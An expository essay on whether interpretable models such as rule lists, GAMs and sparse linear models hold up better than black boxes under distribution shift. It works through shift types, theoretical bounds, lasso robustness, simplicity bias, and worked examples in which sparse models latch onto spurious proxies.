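# Robustness of interpretable versus black-box models under distribution shift

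## What is being compared, and how a fall in performance is measured

A predictive model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a case into a forecast, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month. An analyst fits the rule to past cases with known outcomes, called the training data, and then uses it on new cases. The new cases are rarely exactly like the old ones, because customers change their habits, a hospital buys a different scanner, or a bank moves into another region. Statisticians call any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the new data a distribution shift, and models usually predict worse after one.

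Some models are short enough for a person to read in full, but many of the most powerful are not. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for at least twenty years over whether readable models lose less performance under distribution shift. They might lose less because they contain less that can go wrong, or because a reader can find and remove what will go wrong, and evidence for one of these reasons is not evidence for the other.

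### Readable and unreadable models

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read, whether it takes the form of rules, a short linear formula, a point score, a small decision tree or a sum of curves. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone released from jail will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these three rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they do about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

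An example of a black-box model is a boosted tree ensemble, a standard tool for tabular data. The training program fits a small decision tree, then fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this step, often for hundreds of rounds. The prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs. Five hundred trees with 64 end points each contain 32,000 numbers in total, and changing one input, such as age, can alter the path through most of the trees at once. An analyst can follow any single tree, but nobody can keep the whole sum in mind. Deep neural networks are black boxes for the same reason. Rudin also applies the term to secret models, and COMPAS is a black box only in that sense, since its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it. Secrecy does not change how a formula behaves under shift, so only a model's size and complexity matter here.

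Writers on the subject often run together three properties: simple, sparse and interpretable. A simple model has a plain mathematical form, such as a straight line. A sparse model uses few features or few terms. Neither property guarantees that anyone can read the result. A linear model with 5,000 features is simple in form and quite unreadable, and a deep network that takes only age, income and debt is sparse in its features and still opaque. The generalized additive model (GAM) shows the converse. It adds up one curve per feature,

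score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

and the explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from boosting small trees. The curves can bend or jump, so an EBM is not linear, and it may have forty of them, so it need not be sparse. Yet an analyst can plot each curve and see what ten more years of age add to the score.

Researchers disagree about how readable a model must be to count as interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished simulatability (a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time) from decomposability (each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning). The three-rule list has both properties, while an additive model with forty curves is decomposable but not very simulatable. Lipton's third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For linear regression, for example, one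 can prove that training settles on a unique solution, even with 5,000 features. He concluded that no class of model is inherently interpretable, since a big enough rule list or tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, uses the same levels and caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

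A model's weights can be easy to read and still be misleading. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

These distinctions determine what an experiment is evidence for. The statistician David Hand, the best-known advocate of simple classifiers, compared a linear rule with a "more complicated" model on bank-loan data in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). The complicated model was a single decision tree, which many people would count as interpretable, so his comparison provides evidence about simplicity but almost none about readability.

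A black box may also come with a post-hoc explanation, an approximate account of the model that a second program produces after training. Rudin objects that an explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%. Distribution shift strengthens her objection, because the target data may contain many more of the kind of case the explanation gets wrong.

### What can shift

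The source is the environment that supplies the training data, and the target is the environment where the model is used. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) use "environment" to mean anything that can change the character of the data, including the period, the institution, the policy in force and the measuring device. If X is the recorded features and Y is the outcome, P(X) describes how often each combination of features occurs, P(Y) how often each outcome occurs, and P(Y|X) how often each outcome occurs among cases with given features.

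In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Suppose a bank that has lent mostly to homeowners in their forties starts to advertise to students. Young applicants become common, but a young applicant with a given income and debts is as likely to repay as before. The model now has to make predictions for applicants who were rare in its training data.

In label shift, P(Y) changes. Suppose a model that predicts death in intensive care is trained at a hospital where 10% of patients die, then used at a referral centre where 20% do. Suppose also that the records of patients who die are distributed the same way in both places, as are those of survivors. By Bayes' rule, the odds of death for a patient with any given record are now (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.10/0.90) = 2.25 times what they were. If the model assigns a patient a 30% risk, the true risk is about 49%.

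Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome for a given record. Lipton describes how people can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before. If enough of them do, a low ratio no longer indicates the same ability to repay. The credit score in his example is a logistic regression, and its maker, FICO, gave interpretability as a reason for choosing that form.

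The categories overlap. The intensive-care example begins as label shift, but P(Y|X), the patient's risk given the record, also changes. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, say that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three kinds. An analyst comparing two models across two hospitals will seldom know which kind caused a fall in performance.

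Much of the fall in performance comes from shortcuts, which are features or rules that predict well in the source for a reason that need not hold in the target. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that learned to use the word "portable" on the image. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to walk to the radiology department, so the word predicts disease, but it would stop doing so in a hospital that used portable machines for everybody. The word is a spurious proxy, meaning a recorded feature that stands in for the real cause, here the severity of the illness, and can lose that link elsewhere.

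*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as a property of the data and a shortcut as a model's reliance on it. According to the survey, some spurious correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, and others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, since someone classifying birds by habitat would be right to use the background. A shortcut does no harm as long as the correlation holds, so tests on held-out source data do not expose it.

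The definition of a shortcut applies to interpretable models as well as black boxes. Lin and colleagues point out that an environment-specific cue may be linearly related to the outcome, in which case a linear model will learn it as readily as any other. A preference for short models doesn't screen out such cues either. Rudin's rule-list algorithm minimises the training error plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm keeps a rule only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point, which a good shortcut easily does.

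### Three different measurements

A fall in performance is usually measured by the shift gap, which is performance on new data from the source minus performance on data from the target. Both sets must exclude cases used in training, or ordinary overfitting would inflate the gap. Gardner and colleagues subtract source from target instead, so falls are negative in their tables. Their well-tuned boosted trees lose about 6 percentage points of accuracy when predicting hospital readmission for patients from a different admission source, and about 23 when predicting home-loan repayment for borrowers in a different risk band.

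The gap does not measure how good a model is. Take three invented models of the same outcome:

| Model | Accuracy in source | Accuracy in target | Shift gap | Errors per 1,000 target cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 76% | 4 points | 240 |
| B | 88% | 80% | 8 points | 200 |
| C, which always predicts the commoner outcome | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 300 |

A's accuracy falls by 4 points and B's by 8, but B is still the better model to use in the target. C's accuracy does not fall at all, yet C is the worst of the three. A would overtake B only if B's extra fall, which is 4 points here, exceeded its 8-point lead in the source. The comparison also depends on the scale used. A's error rate rises by a fifth and B's by two-thirds, so a paper that reports relative increases in error will make B look more fragile than one that reports points of accuracy, even if both use the same predictions.

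Part of a performance gap may come from the data rather than the model. If the recorded features carry less information about the outcome in the target data, even the best possible rule is less accurate there. A single model's gap is therefore hard to interpret, and it is more useful to compare models trained on the same source data and tested on the same target data.

Accuracy also misses some failures. The intensive-care patient with a stated risk of 30% and a true risk of 49% is classed as "survives" under a 50% cut-off either way, so the error does not change the accuracy score. But it matters to a doctor who allots beds by the stated risk. Statisticians use the term calibration drift for a mismatch between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies that grows over time. A model's calibration can drift badly while the model still ranks patients in the right order.

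It also matters whether a fall can be predicted, because an analyst learns the gap and the remaining accuracy only once target outcomes come in, which takes two years for a two-year loan. Suppose a bank could say beforehand that A would lose between 3 and 5 points, while B might lose anything from 2 to 20. It could reasonably pick A, even though B happened to come out ahead. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) makes that choice for clinical medicine. He prefers models with known and stable behaviour to models that perform "miraculously well under certain conditions" and may then fail badly. This is a value judgement, as he says, but he also assumes that readable models do behave more predictably, which is a factual question.

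### The claims in dispute

The case for interpretable models under shift comes down to four claims:

- They fall less than black boxes.
- Their fall is easier to foresee.
- A person who reads one can see its shortcuts.
- Removing a shortcut that someone has seen makes the model better in the target.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. For instance, a reader might spot a bad feature and delete it, but the refitted model might then rely on a closely related one.

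Hand argued that simple models lose less performance when the distribution shifts, because the coarse features they capture are more likely to persist than the fine detail that an elaborate model adds. Rudin argues mostly that analysts who can read a model find faults in their data, correct them, and end up with better predictions than a more complex method would have given. Her X-ray example supports this less than she suggests. She writes that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", but the researchers did notice it, and they were using a neural network. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who develops additive models for medicine, supplied the best-known case in 2015 with a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die.

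Lipton doubts that readability as such brings these benefits. He argues that the word covers several properties, so anyone who claims an advantage for it must first define it and then show the advantage. The philosopher Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020) and challenges the common belief that there is an important black-box problem at all, arguing in part that "interpretability" is too imprecise to solve the problems that led people to ask for it. Grote favours interpretable design in medicine but grants that transparency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a model to work in new settings, since larger and more varied training data might achieve the same. He asks for more empirical studies.

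The dispute has become more pressing because people increasingly inspect models they did not build. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in the same study the agents failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks for running models. These figures describe research at one AI company, and banks and hospitals may be well behind it. Still, an analyst who has assembled a dataset by hand often knows why a column is there and how it might mislead, while someone who signs off an agent's model may have only the model to go by.

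## Mathematical arguments that a restricted model loses less

Of the four claims, the first, that interpretable models lose less performance under distribution shift, has the most mathematical support. However, the theorems concern restricted models and rarely mention readability. An analyst restricts a model by choosing it from a smaller set of candidate rules, such as straight lines only, or by adding a penalty for elaborate rules. Most interpretable models are restricted in this sense, but so is a deep network trained with a heavy penalty on its weights. A theorem showing that restriction helps therefore supports using such a network too.

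### Coarse features and fine ones

Hand starts from diminishing returns. An analyst who builds a model captures the largest patterns first and then refines, and each refinement tends to gain less than the one before. His illustration is a regression in which every predictor has the same correlation τ with the outcome and the same correlation ρ with every other predictor. With d predictors, the share of the outcome's variance that stays unexplained comes to

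V(d) = 1 − dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ).

If τ and ρ are both 0.5, the first predictor explains 25% of the variance, the second adds 8.3 percentage points and the third adds 4.2. The total can never exceed 50%, however many predictors are added. All the predictors are equally good on their own, but the later ones add little because they mostly repeat the earlier ones. Hand notes that the gains usually shrink faster in practice because analysts put the best predictors in first.

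Careful tuning of the weights brings little improvement when predictors correlate strongly with each other, because an equally weighted score is then close to a score with any other set of positive weights. By Hand's formula, the correlation between the two scores is at least 0.64 for ten predictors with pairwise correlations of 0.6.

He also claims that coarse features outlast fine ones. A diagnostic rule built at one hospital partly reflects who seeks treatment there, how ill they are and how old they are. Its broad outline may hold at other hospitals, but he expects its details to apply only at the first.

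The diminishing returns follow from algebra, but the claim about persistence is a conjecture that the algebra does not imply. A feature that adds little to overall accuracy can stay predictive permanently, such as a rare genetic disorder that is always fatal. A new law can also make an important feature useless overnight by banning the loan product that most defaulters used to take. Even if fine detail does tend to stop working, the elaborate model loses only its small advantage. It does worse than the simple model only if the detail increases its error on the target distribution.

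In *Comment*, a reply published alongside Hand's article, Friedman (2006) agreed that the remedy for drift is to fit the training data less closely, but denied that older, simpler methods are specially suited to this. Nearly all modern methods have a setting that adjusts them from a single constant prediction to a highly complex function, so an analyst who expects drift can choose a simpler model than the one that performs best on held-out source data. Some older methods restrict too little. Ordinary logistic regression, for example, breaks down when there are many more predictors than cases. Friedman saw no prior reason to expect one heavily restricted method to beat another unless one knows how the population will drift. I think his objection defeats any attempt to use Hand's argument as a case for readability, because five hundred heavily penalised trees may capture only coarse features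 and still be unreadable.

### A ceiling on the target error

A more formal argument comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a class H of candidate rules for a yes-or-no outcome and prove that, for every rule h in the class,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The divergence d measures how far apart the source and target are with respect to the rules in H. The cases on which two rules disagree can make up a different share of the source than of the target, and d is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of rules in H. The quantity λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no rule in H has low error on both the source and the target.

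The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule with the lowest combined error.

1. Wherever h is wrong in the target, either h* is wrong as well or the two rules disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most ½d.
3. In the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

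Adding these up gives the bound, with λ as the two errors of h* together.

A smaller class, say trees with three splits instead of deep trees, has fewer pairs of rules, so the largest difference between source and target can only shrink or stay the same. It also has fewer rules that might do well in both places, so λ can only grow or stay the same. In an extreme case, the class contains just two rules, "always yes" and "always no". These rules disagree everywhere or nowhere, so d is zero. If the rarer outcome makes up 30% of cases in both environments, λ is 0.6, and the bound for the better rule is 0.3 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.9, although its true target error is 0.3. At the other extreme, a class that contains every possible rule has the lowest λ, but if source and target have no cases in common, ½d reaches 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

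An analyst estimates d from samples without outcomes, by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. The estimate needs an allowance for chance, which also grows with the richness of the class. Two of the terms are therefore smaller when the class is small, but this does not show that small classes are safer, because nobody can calculate λ without outcomes from the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that an analyst with enough target outcomes would not need to transfer a model.

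An upper bound also cannot rank two models. If one model's error is at most 40% and another's at most 60%, the true errors may be 35% and 20%. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,600 word features to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, with clothing reviews as the target. For classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews, the distance term alone was well above ½, so the bound did not guarantee performance better than chance. The distance did help to show which product categories were better sources for clothing, but they did not compare different classes of model. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz (2023) evaluated existing bounds on image tasks and found all of them vacuous, which is not evidence that the networks themselves fail.

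Bounds built on other measures of complexity can favour the larger model. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), the bound's term for sensitivity to shift is the distance between source and target multiplied by a constant L, which limits how steeply the loss can change as a case changes. Under this bound, a smooth deep network could have a better guarantee than a three-leaf tree, whose prediction jumps at each cut-off. For in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input, *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives a bound under which robustness grows with the model's capacity.

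One sharper result concerns additive models, the family that GAMs belong to. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, study models of the form f(u) + g(v), where f comes from a simple class, such as straight lines, and g from a richer one. They assume covariate shift and a true relation that is itself additive. Let ν be the largest factor by which any combination of u and v becomes more common in the target, and νᵥ the same factor for v alone. Let E be the model's excess error in the source (its error above the best possible) and E_f the part of E that comes from f. The standard bound on the excess error in the target is νE. Theirs is

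2(νE_f + νᵥE).

Suppose combinations of u and v become up to 20 times as common, but values of v only up to twice as common. With E = 0.10 and E_f = 0.005, the standard bound is 2.0 and the theorem's bound is 0.6. The theorem's bound is lower because a simple f can be learned accurately from little data, so even a large shift in u magnifies only a small error. An analyst with a GAM could use this to judge which features can safely shift. However, the theorem compares features within a single model, and g may be a deep network. In the paper's experiments, deep learning models were also more robust to shifts in simple features than in complex ones.

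### When it pays to leave out a curve

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the purpose of such theory is to make assumptions explicit, since nothing can guarantee success on every new distribution. Lin and colleagues do this unusually cleanly by comparing the errors of two models directly, which gives an equation instead of an upper bound.

Let m(X) be the average outcome among cases with features X. Lin and colleagues split it into a linear part ℓ, which is the same in source and target, and a nonlinear part g, which may differ:

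- in the source, m(X) = ℓ(X) + gₛ(X);
- in the target, m(X) = ℓ(X) + gₜ(X).

The outcome is m(X) plus noise. With unlimited source data, the linear model learns ℓ and the flexible model learns ℓ + gₛ. ‖g‖² denotes the average of g(X)², and ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ denotes the average of gₛ(X)gₜ(X).

In the target, the linear model misses gₜ entirely, so its mean squared error is ‖gₜ‖² plus the noise variance. The flexible model predicts gₛ where the truth is gₜ, so its error is ‖gₜ − gₛ‖² plus the same noise variance. Subtracting the first error from the second, and expanding the square, gives

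flexible error − linear error = ‖gₛ‖² − 2⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩.

The overlap A = ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ / ‖gₛ‖² measures how much of the source curve remains in the target. The difference is positive, meaning the linear model has lower error on the target, exactly when A is below ½.

The threshold is easiest to see when the target curve is the source curve multiplied by A. A model that omits the curve is off by A times the source curve's size, and a model that keeps it is off by 1 − A times that size. The two are equal when A is one half. With a source curve of size 1 and a noise variance of 1, the linear model's source error is 2 and the flexible model's is 1. Their target errors are as follows.

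| Overlap A | Linear model, target error | Flexible model, target error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (curve reverses) | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 0 (curve vanishes) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| 1 (no change) | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At an overlap of 0.3, the linear model's error goes from twice the flexible model's on the source to about three-quarters of it on the target. The flexible model is harmed because it still applies the source's curve, which is mostly absent from the target. Hand's argument depended on such harm but did not establish it. The linear model's error falls from 2 to 1.09 because the target is closer to a straight line than the source is.

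Here too, the model that loses less accuracy is not necessarily the better one. Between source and target, the flexible model's error rises by 2‖gₛ‖²(1 − A) more than the linear model's, so it loses more accuracy whenever the overlap A is below 1, but it is the less accurate model in the target only when A is below ½. At an overlap of 0.7, the flexible model's error rises from 1 to 1.09 and the linear model's drops from 2 to 1.49, which still leaves the flexible model more accurate. *Epistemic Compression* (2026), a recent restatement of Hand's idea, counts a smaller loss of accuracy as a win for the simple model even where the complex model stays more accurate in the target. Under that rule, the linear model would win at an overlap of 0.7.

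With limited data both models also make estimation errors. If V_F and V_L are the average squared estimation errors of the flexible and the linear model, the linear model wins when

A < ½ + (V_F − V_L) / (2‖gₛ‖²).

With V_F = 0.3, V_L = 0.1 and a curve of size 1, the threshold rises to 0.6. The formula assumes that the estimation errors are, on average, uncorrelated with the curves, which Lin and colleagues call a strong simplification. They add that a well-regularised flexible model may have a small V_F, so the threshold need not rise.

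The equation assumes that the features have the same distribution in both environments, the noise averages zero for any given X, squared error is the right measure, and the linear part does not change. The last assumption matters most. If the linear part shifts and the curve g is stable instead, as with a linear shortcut, both models use the same outdated line in the target environment. The linear model also lacks the curve, so its squared error is higher by ‖g‖² however large the shift.

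The assumption about the features is also strong, since few real shifts leave P(X) unchanged. If the true relation is y = x², the best straight line has a slope of 1 when x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 3 when x is spread evenly from 1 to 2. A change in the distribution of the features alone can therefore make a linear model wrong.

Lin and colleagues point to unrecorded factors to explain why the curved part would be the one that changes. Suppose a hospital does not record frailty, but its doctors order few tests for very old, frail patients. A flexible model can learn that the combination of great age and few tests predicts death. At a hospital that gives everyone the same tests, the number of tests no longer helps predict death. The missing information harms predictions here only because the link between the recorded and unrecorded facts differs between hospitals.

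They also cite a special case in which measurement error weakens the curved components of a relation more than the linear one. A patient's true state and the recorded reading are both normally distributed and standardised, with correlation r. Replacing the true state by the reading multiplies the linear component by r, the quadratic by r² and the cubic by r³. If r is 0.9 in the source and 0.6 in the target, which has a poorer instrument, the linear component keeps 67% of its source size, the quadratic 44% and the cubic 30%. The components are uncorrelated, so the one-half rule applies to each separately, and it favours keeping the linear component and dropping the other two. Hand's conjecture is provably right in this case. It fails if the move is from the poor instrument to the good one, because every component is then stronger in the target than in the source and the flexible model performs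 better.

### Penalties as protection

Analysts often obtain a sparse model with the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Let y be the outcomes of the training cases, X the table of their features with one column per feature, and w the weights. In one common version the lasso minimises

‖y − Xw‖ + c(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|),

where ‖y − Xw‖ is the square root of the sum of squared errors. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, prove that this is the same problem as ordinary regression against an adversary. The adversary sees the weights and may then alter each column of the table by any vector of length up to c, and the analyst picks the weights that do best in the worst case.

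For fixed weights, a change of length c in column i changes the vector of errors by at most c|wᵢ|, so all the changes together lengthen it by at most c(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|). The adversary can reach this bound by pointing every change along the existing error vector, with the sign that lengthens it. The worst case therefore equals the lasso's objective, and the same weights minimise both. Roughly, a feature gets zero weight if some permitted change would make it irrelevant.

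*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) concludes that the lasso relies only on the "most stable" features. The theorem shows stability only against small measurement errors, and a shortcut feature usually changes by much more than that. For example, suppose the word "portable" appears on 500 of 1,000 chest X-rays in the training data and on every X-ray in the target. Making the training column match the target means changing 500 zeros to ones, a change of length √500, or about 22. The column itself has the same length, so an adversary allowed to change each column by that much could erase it and every other column of that length. A uniform lasso penalty strong enough to guard against this shift would therefore set all the weights to zero.

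Xu and colleagues allow a separate budget for each feature. An analyst could therefore penalise only the word "portable", but would first have to know which feature was going to fail.

Models that are not sparse can also have this kind of robustness. If the adversary has one budget for the whole table instead of one per column, Xu and colleagues obtain a penalty on the Euclidean length of w, which shrinks the weights but generally keeps every feature. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) treats the elastic net, which mixes the two penalties, as protection against both kinds of disturbance. Xu and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that encourages sparsity cannot be stable, which is another sense of robustness.

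More shrinkage is not always safer, either. Ridge regression shrinks a model's weights by penalising the sum of their squares. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that under covariate shift or a shift in the regression relation, the best penalty can be negative, which inflates the weights. This might help if, for example, y rises by 1 per unit of x in the source and by 2 in the target, because any shrinkage would move the weight further from 2.

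The modest advice not to fit the training data perfectly has firmer support. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) study invariance properties, which analysts impose so that a classifier will be fair or hold up in new environments. They prove that, even in very simple settings, a learning rule that fits its training data perfectly will not satisfy these properties, and they give an algorithm that satisfies them without fitting the data perfectly. Small interpretable models seldom fit perfectly, but an analyst can also keep a boosted ensemble from doing so by stopping its training early.

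### Assuming that the simplest rule is the true one

Often several rules fit the source data equally well and differ only on cases that the source lacks, so the data cannot show which rule is right. These rules form an extreme case of a Rashomon set. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) handle this ambiguity by assuming that the true rule has the lowest complexity R of all the rules that fit the source best, where R is a chosen measure such as the sum of squared weights. They also assume covariate shift and a model class that contains the true rule.

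Under these conditions and some technical ones, they study an estimator that minimises the training loss plus a multiple of R. If the true rule is simpler than every rival by at least a fixed gap Δ, their bound on the excess error in the target shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases. Part of the bound is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples that part. If some rivals are almost as simple as the true rule, the bound still shrinks, but more slowly, provided that the parameters of those rivals are also very close to those of the true rule.

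Their evidence for the assumption comes partly from a small neural network that learned to copy three input numbers. They trained it on inputs near four corners of a cube and tested it near the other four, where it copied correctly. They then trained more than a hundred other networks to copy near the first four corners but give altered answers near the rest. These networks consistently had larger weights. However, copying is one of the simplest functions, and the researchers created the alternatives by altering it, so the assumption was very likely to hold here. They also define "simple" as having small weights, which alone don't make a network interpretable.

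Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain why older theory cannot support the assumption. Classical theorems connect simplicity with good prediction for classes of models, because training error is a good guide to error on new cases when the class is small. No theorem makes this connection for a simple individual model within a large class. They argue that the word "simplicity" is then used in place of a theorem. The classical results also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, so they do not cover a shift. Ge and colleagues state their assumption openly, which meets part of the criticism, but someone who uses the theorem still has to defend the assumption for the problem at hand.

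The theorem can fail to apply in ordinary cases. Suppose a hospital that treats only non-smokers trains a model of heart disease. Smoking never varies in its data, so the data contain no information about its effect, and the simplest model gives it a weight of zero. The theorem applies only if smoking really has no effect. Or suppose that all the waterbirds in a set of photographs appear in front of water. Background and body shape then predict equally well, and if the background is the simpler rule, the estimator selects it, even with more photographs of the same kind.

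Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when a preference for simplicity helps and when it hurts. They treat learning as compression. A rule has a fixed cost, the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, and a running cost, the extra bits per training case that its imperfect predictions require. The learner picks the rule with the lowest total. Take three invented rules:

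| Rule | Fixed cost | Extra bits per case | Cheapest when the number of cases is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | below 2,000 |
| Robust rule | 500 | 0.10 | 2,000 to 25,000 |
| Complex rule that also uses cues to the environment | 3,000 | 0 | above 25,000 |

With few data, a preference for simplicity leads the learner to choose the shortcut. With a moderate amount, it keeps the learner from using environment-specific cues, because they take too long to describe. With plenty of data, it no longer prevents their use, and the model may fail in a new environment. There may also be no amount of data at which the learner chooses the robust rule, for example if the shortcut is both simpler and more predictive.

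Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training neural networks on images of handwritten digits to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's shape determined the answer, its colour was a simple shortcut, and a set of watermarks gave a predictive cue that took many bits to memorise. As the training set grew, the networks switched between these features in the order that the compression theory predicts.

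The strength of the shortcut matters as well as the amount of data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two ways of training a network on digit images that contain a misleading pixel. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, tends to produce simpler solutions than the newer method, Muon. It did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature. Once the pixel was bright enough, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied mainly on the pixel, and Muon did better.

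## How sparse models come to rest on spurious proxies

A learner that prefers simple rules adopts a shortcut when the shortcut is both simple and strongly predictive. Limiting a model to a few features adds a separate pressure toward shortcuts, because training keeps the features that best predict the outcome in the source data. A proxy can predict better than the cause itself if staff record the proxy with less error.

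### A clean proxy and a noisy cause

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate on arrival how ill each patient is. A full examination later establishes the true severity Y, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Two features are available at the door:

- X₁ = Y + noise of variance 1, a blood test that responds to the illness itself, but imprecisely;
- S = Y + noise of variance 0.25, an urgency score that an experienced nurse assigns by looking at the patient.

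At the target hospital, staff set the urgency score S according to how busy the ward is. S still has a variance of 1.25 but is unrelated to Y, while the blood test has the same relationship to Y as before.

When S is the only feature, its best weight is its covariance with Y divided by its variance, or 1/1.25 = 0.8. The source error is then 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.20. In the target, the prediction is uncorrelated with Y, so their variances add and the error is 1 + 0.8² × 1.25 = 1.80. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

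| Model | Prediction | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.17 X₁ + 0.67 S | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| S alone | 0.8 S | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| X₁ alone | 0.5 X₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The average for everybody | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both models that use S do worse in the target than no model at all, and the sparser one does worst. A penalty on each feature favors that sparser model. At a penalty of 0.05 per feature, the total loss is 0.25 for S alone, 0.27 for both features and 0.55 for X₁ alone. S alone has the lowest total loss at any penalty between 0.033 and 0.80, and X₁ alone never has the lowest, whatever the penalty.

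The lasso makes the same choice when the features are on a common scale. If its loss is half the mean squared error, it uses only S for every penalty weight λ between about 0.38 and 0.89, and it does not use X₁ alone at any λ. It also shrinks the coefficient on S, which lowers the target error to 1.16 at λ = 0.5. But analysts often refit the chosen features without the penalty, and that raises the error back to 1.80.

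The model that uses only S is also the easiest to read, because its formula, 0.8 S, shows that it depends entirely on the urgency score. But the formula does not show how nurses arrive at the score, and a doctor may find it reassuring that a model of severity relies on a nurse's judgement of severity. A reader who did suspect the score would have to argue for using the blood test even though its source error is two and a half times as large.

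Sparsity does protect when the cause is measured with less noise than the proxy. With the two noise variances swapped, the one-feature model picks X₁ and has an error of 0.20 in both hospitals. The model with both features still gives S a small weight, so its error rises from 0.17 to 0.28. A sparse model therefore depends heavily on whichever feature is strongest in the source. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* likewise states that models in general tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

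Dense models have an advantage when many features each carry a weak signal of the cause. Suppose the hospital records twenty blood tests, each with independent noise of variance 1. S still predicts better than any single test, so the one-feature model still uses S and its target error remains 1.80. A regression on all 21 features gives S a weight of only 0.16, and its error rises from 0.04 to just 0.10 under the shift. The regression needs enough data to estimate 21 weights, and it would lose this advantage if most of the extra features were proxies that failed together.

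Researchers often test robustness on data built like the first example. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes coloured digits whose shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is more informative in training, so a model limited to one feature would use it, even though the link between colour and class changes from one environment to another.

The paper also argues against simply discarding unstable features. It proves that if the stable and unstable features are independent given the outcome, predictions from a stable feature can guide the refitting of the unstable ones in the target, without any target outcomes. At a hospital where the urgency scale ran backwards, predictions from the blood test could reveal the reversal and make the score S useful again. A model that had already dropped the blood test in favour of S could not be corrected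 this way.

### Penalties on size, and large models

Many analysts penalise the size of the weights instead of their number, and the choice of units then affects which feature the model relies on more. If a hospital multiplies its urgency scores by five, the same prediction needs a weight one fifth the size, and the penalty on that squared weight falls to 1/25 of its previous value. In the first example, if the sum of the squared weights is added to the mean squared error as a penalty, the target error is 0.81 with the original units, 1.43 with S multiplied by five, and 0.65 with X₁ multiplied by five instead.

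Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, prove the general result that a penalty on squared weights least constrains the directions in which the data vary most. They call features in those directions simple. Their work belongs to the literature on simplicity bias, in which Shah and colleagues (2020) argued that neural networks concentrate on simple features. A direction that is simple in this sense need not be sparse, since it may combine thousands of features.

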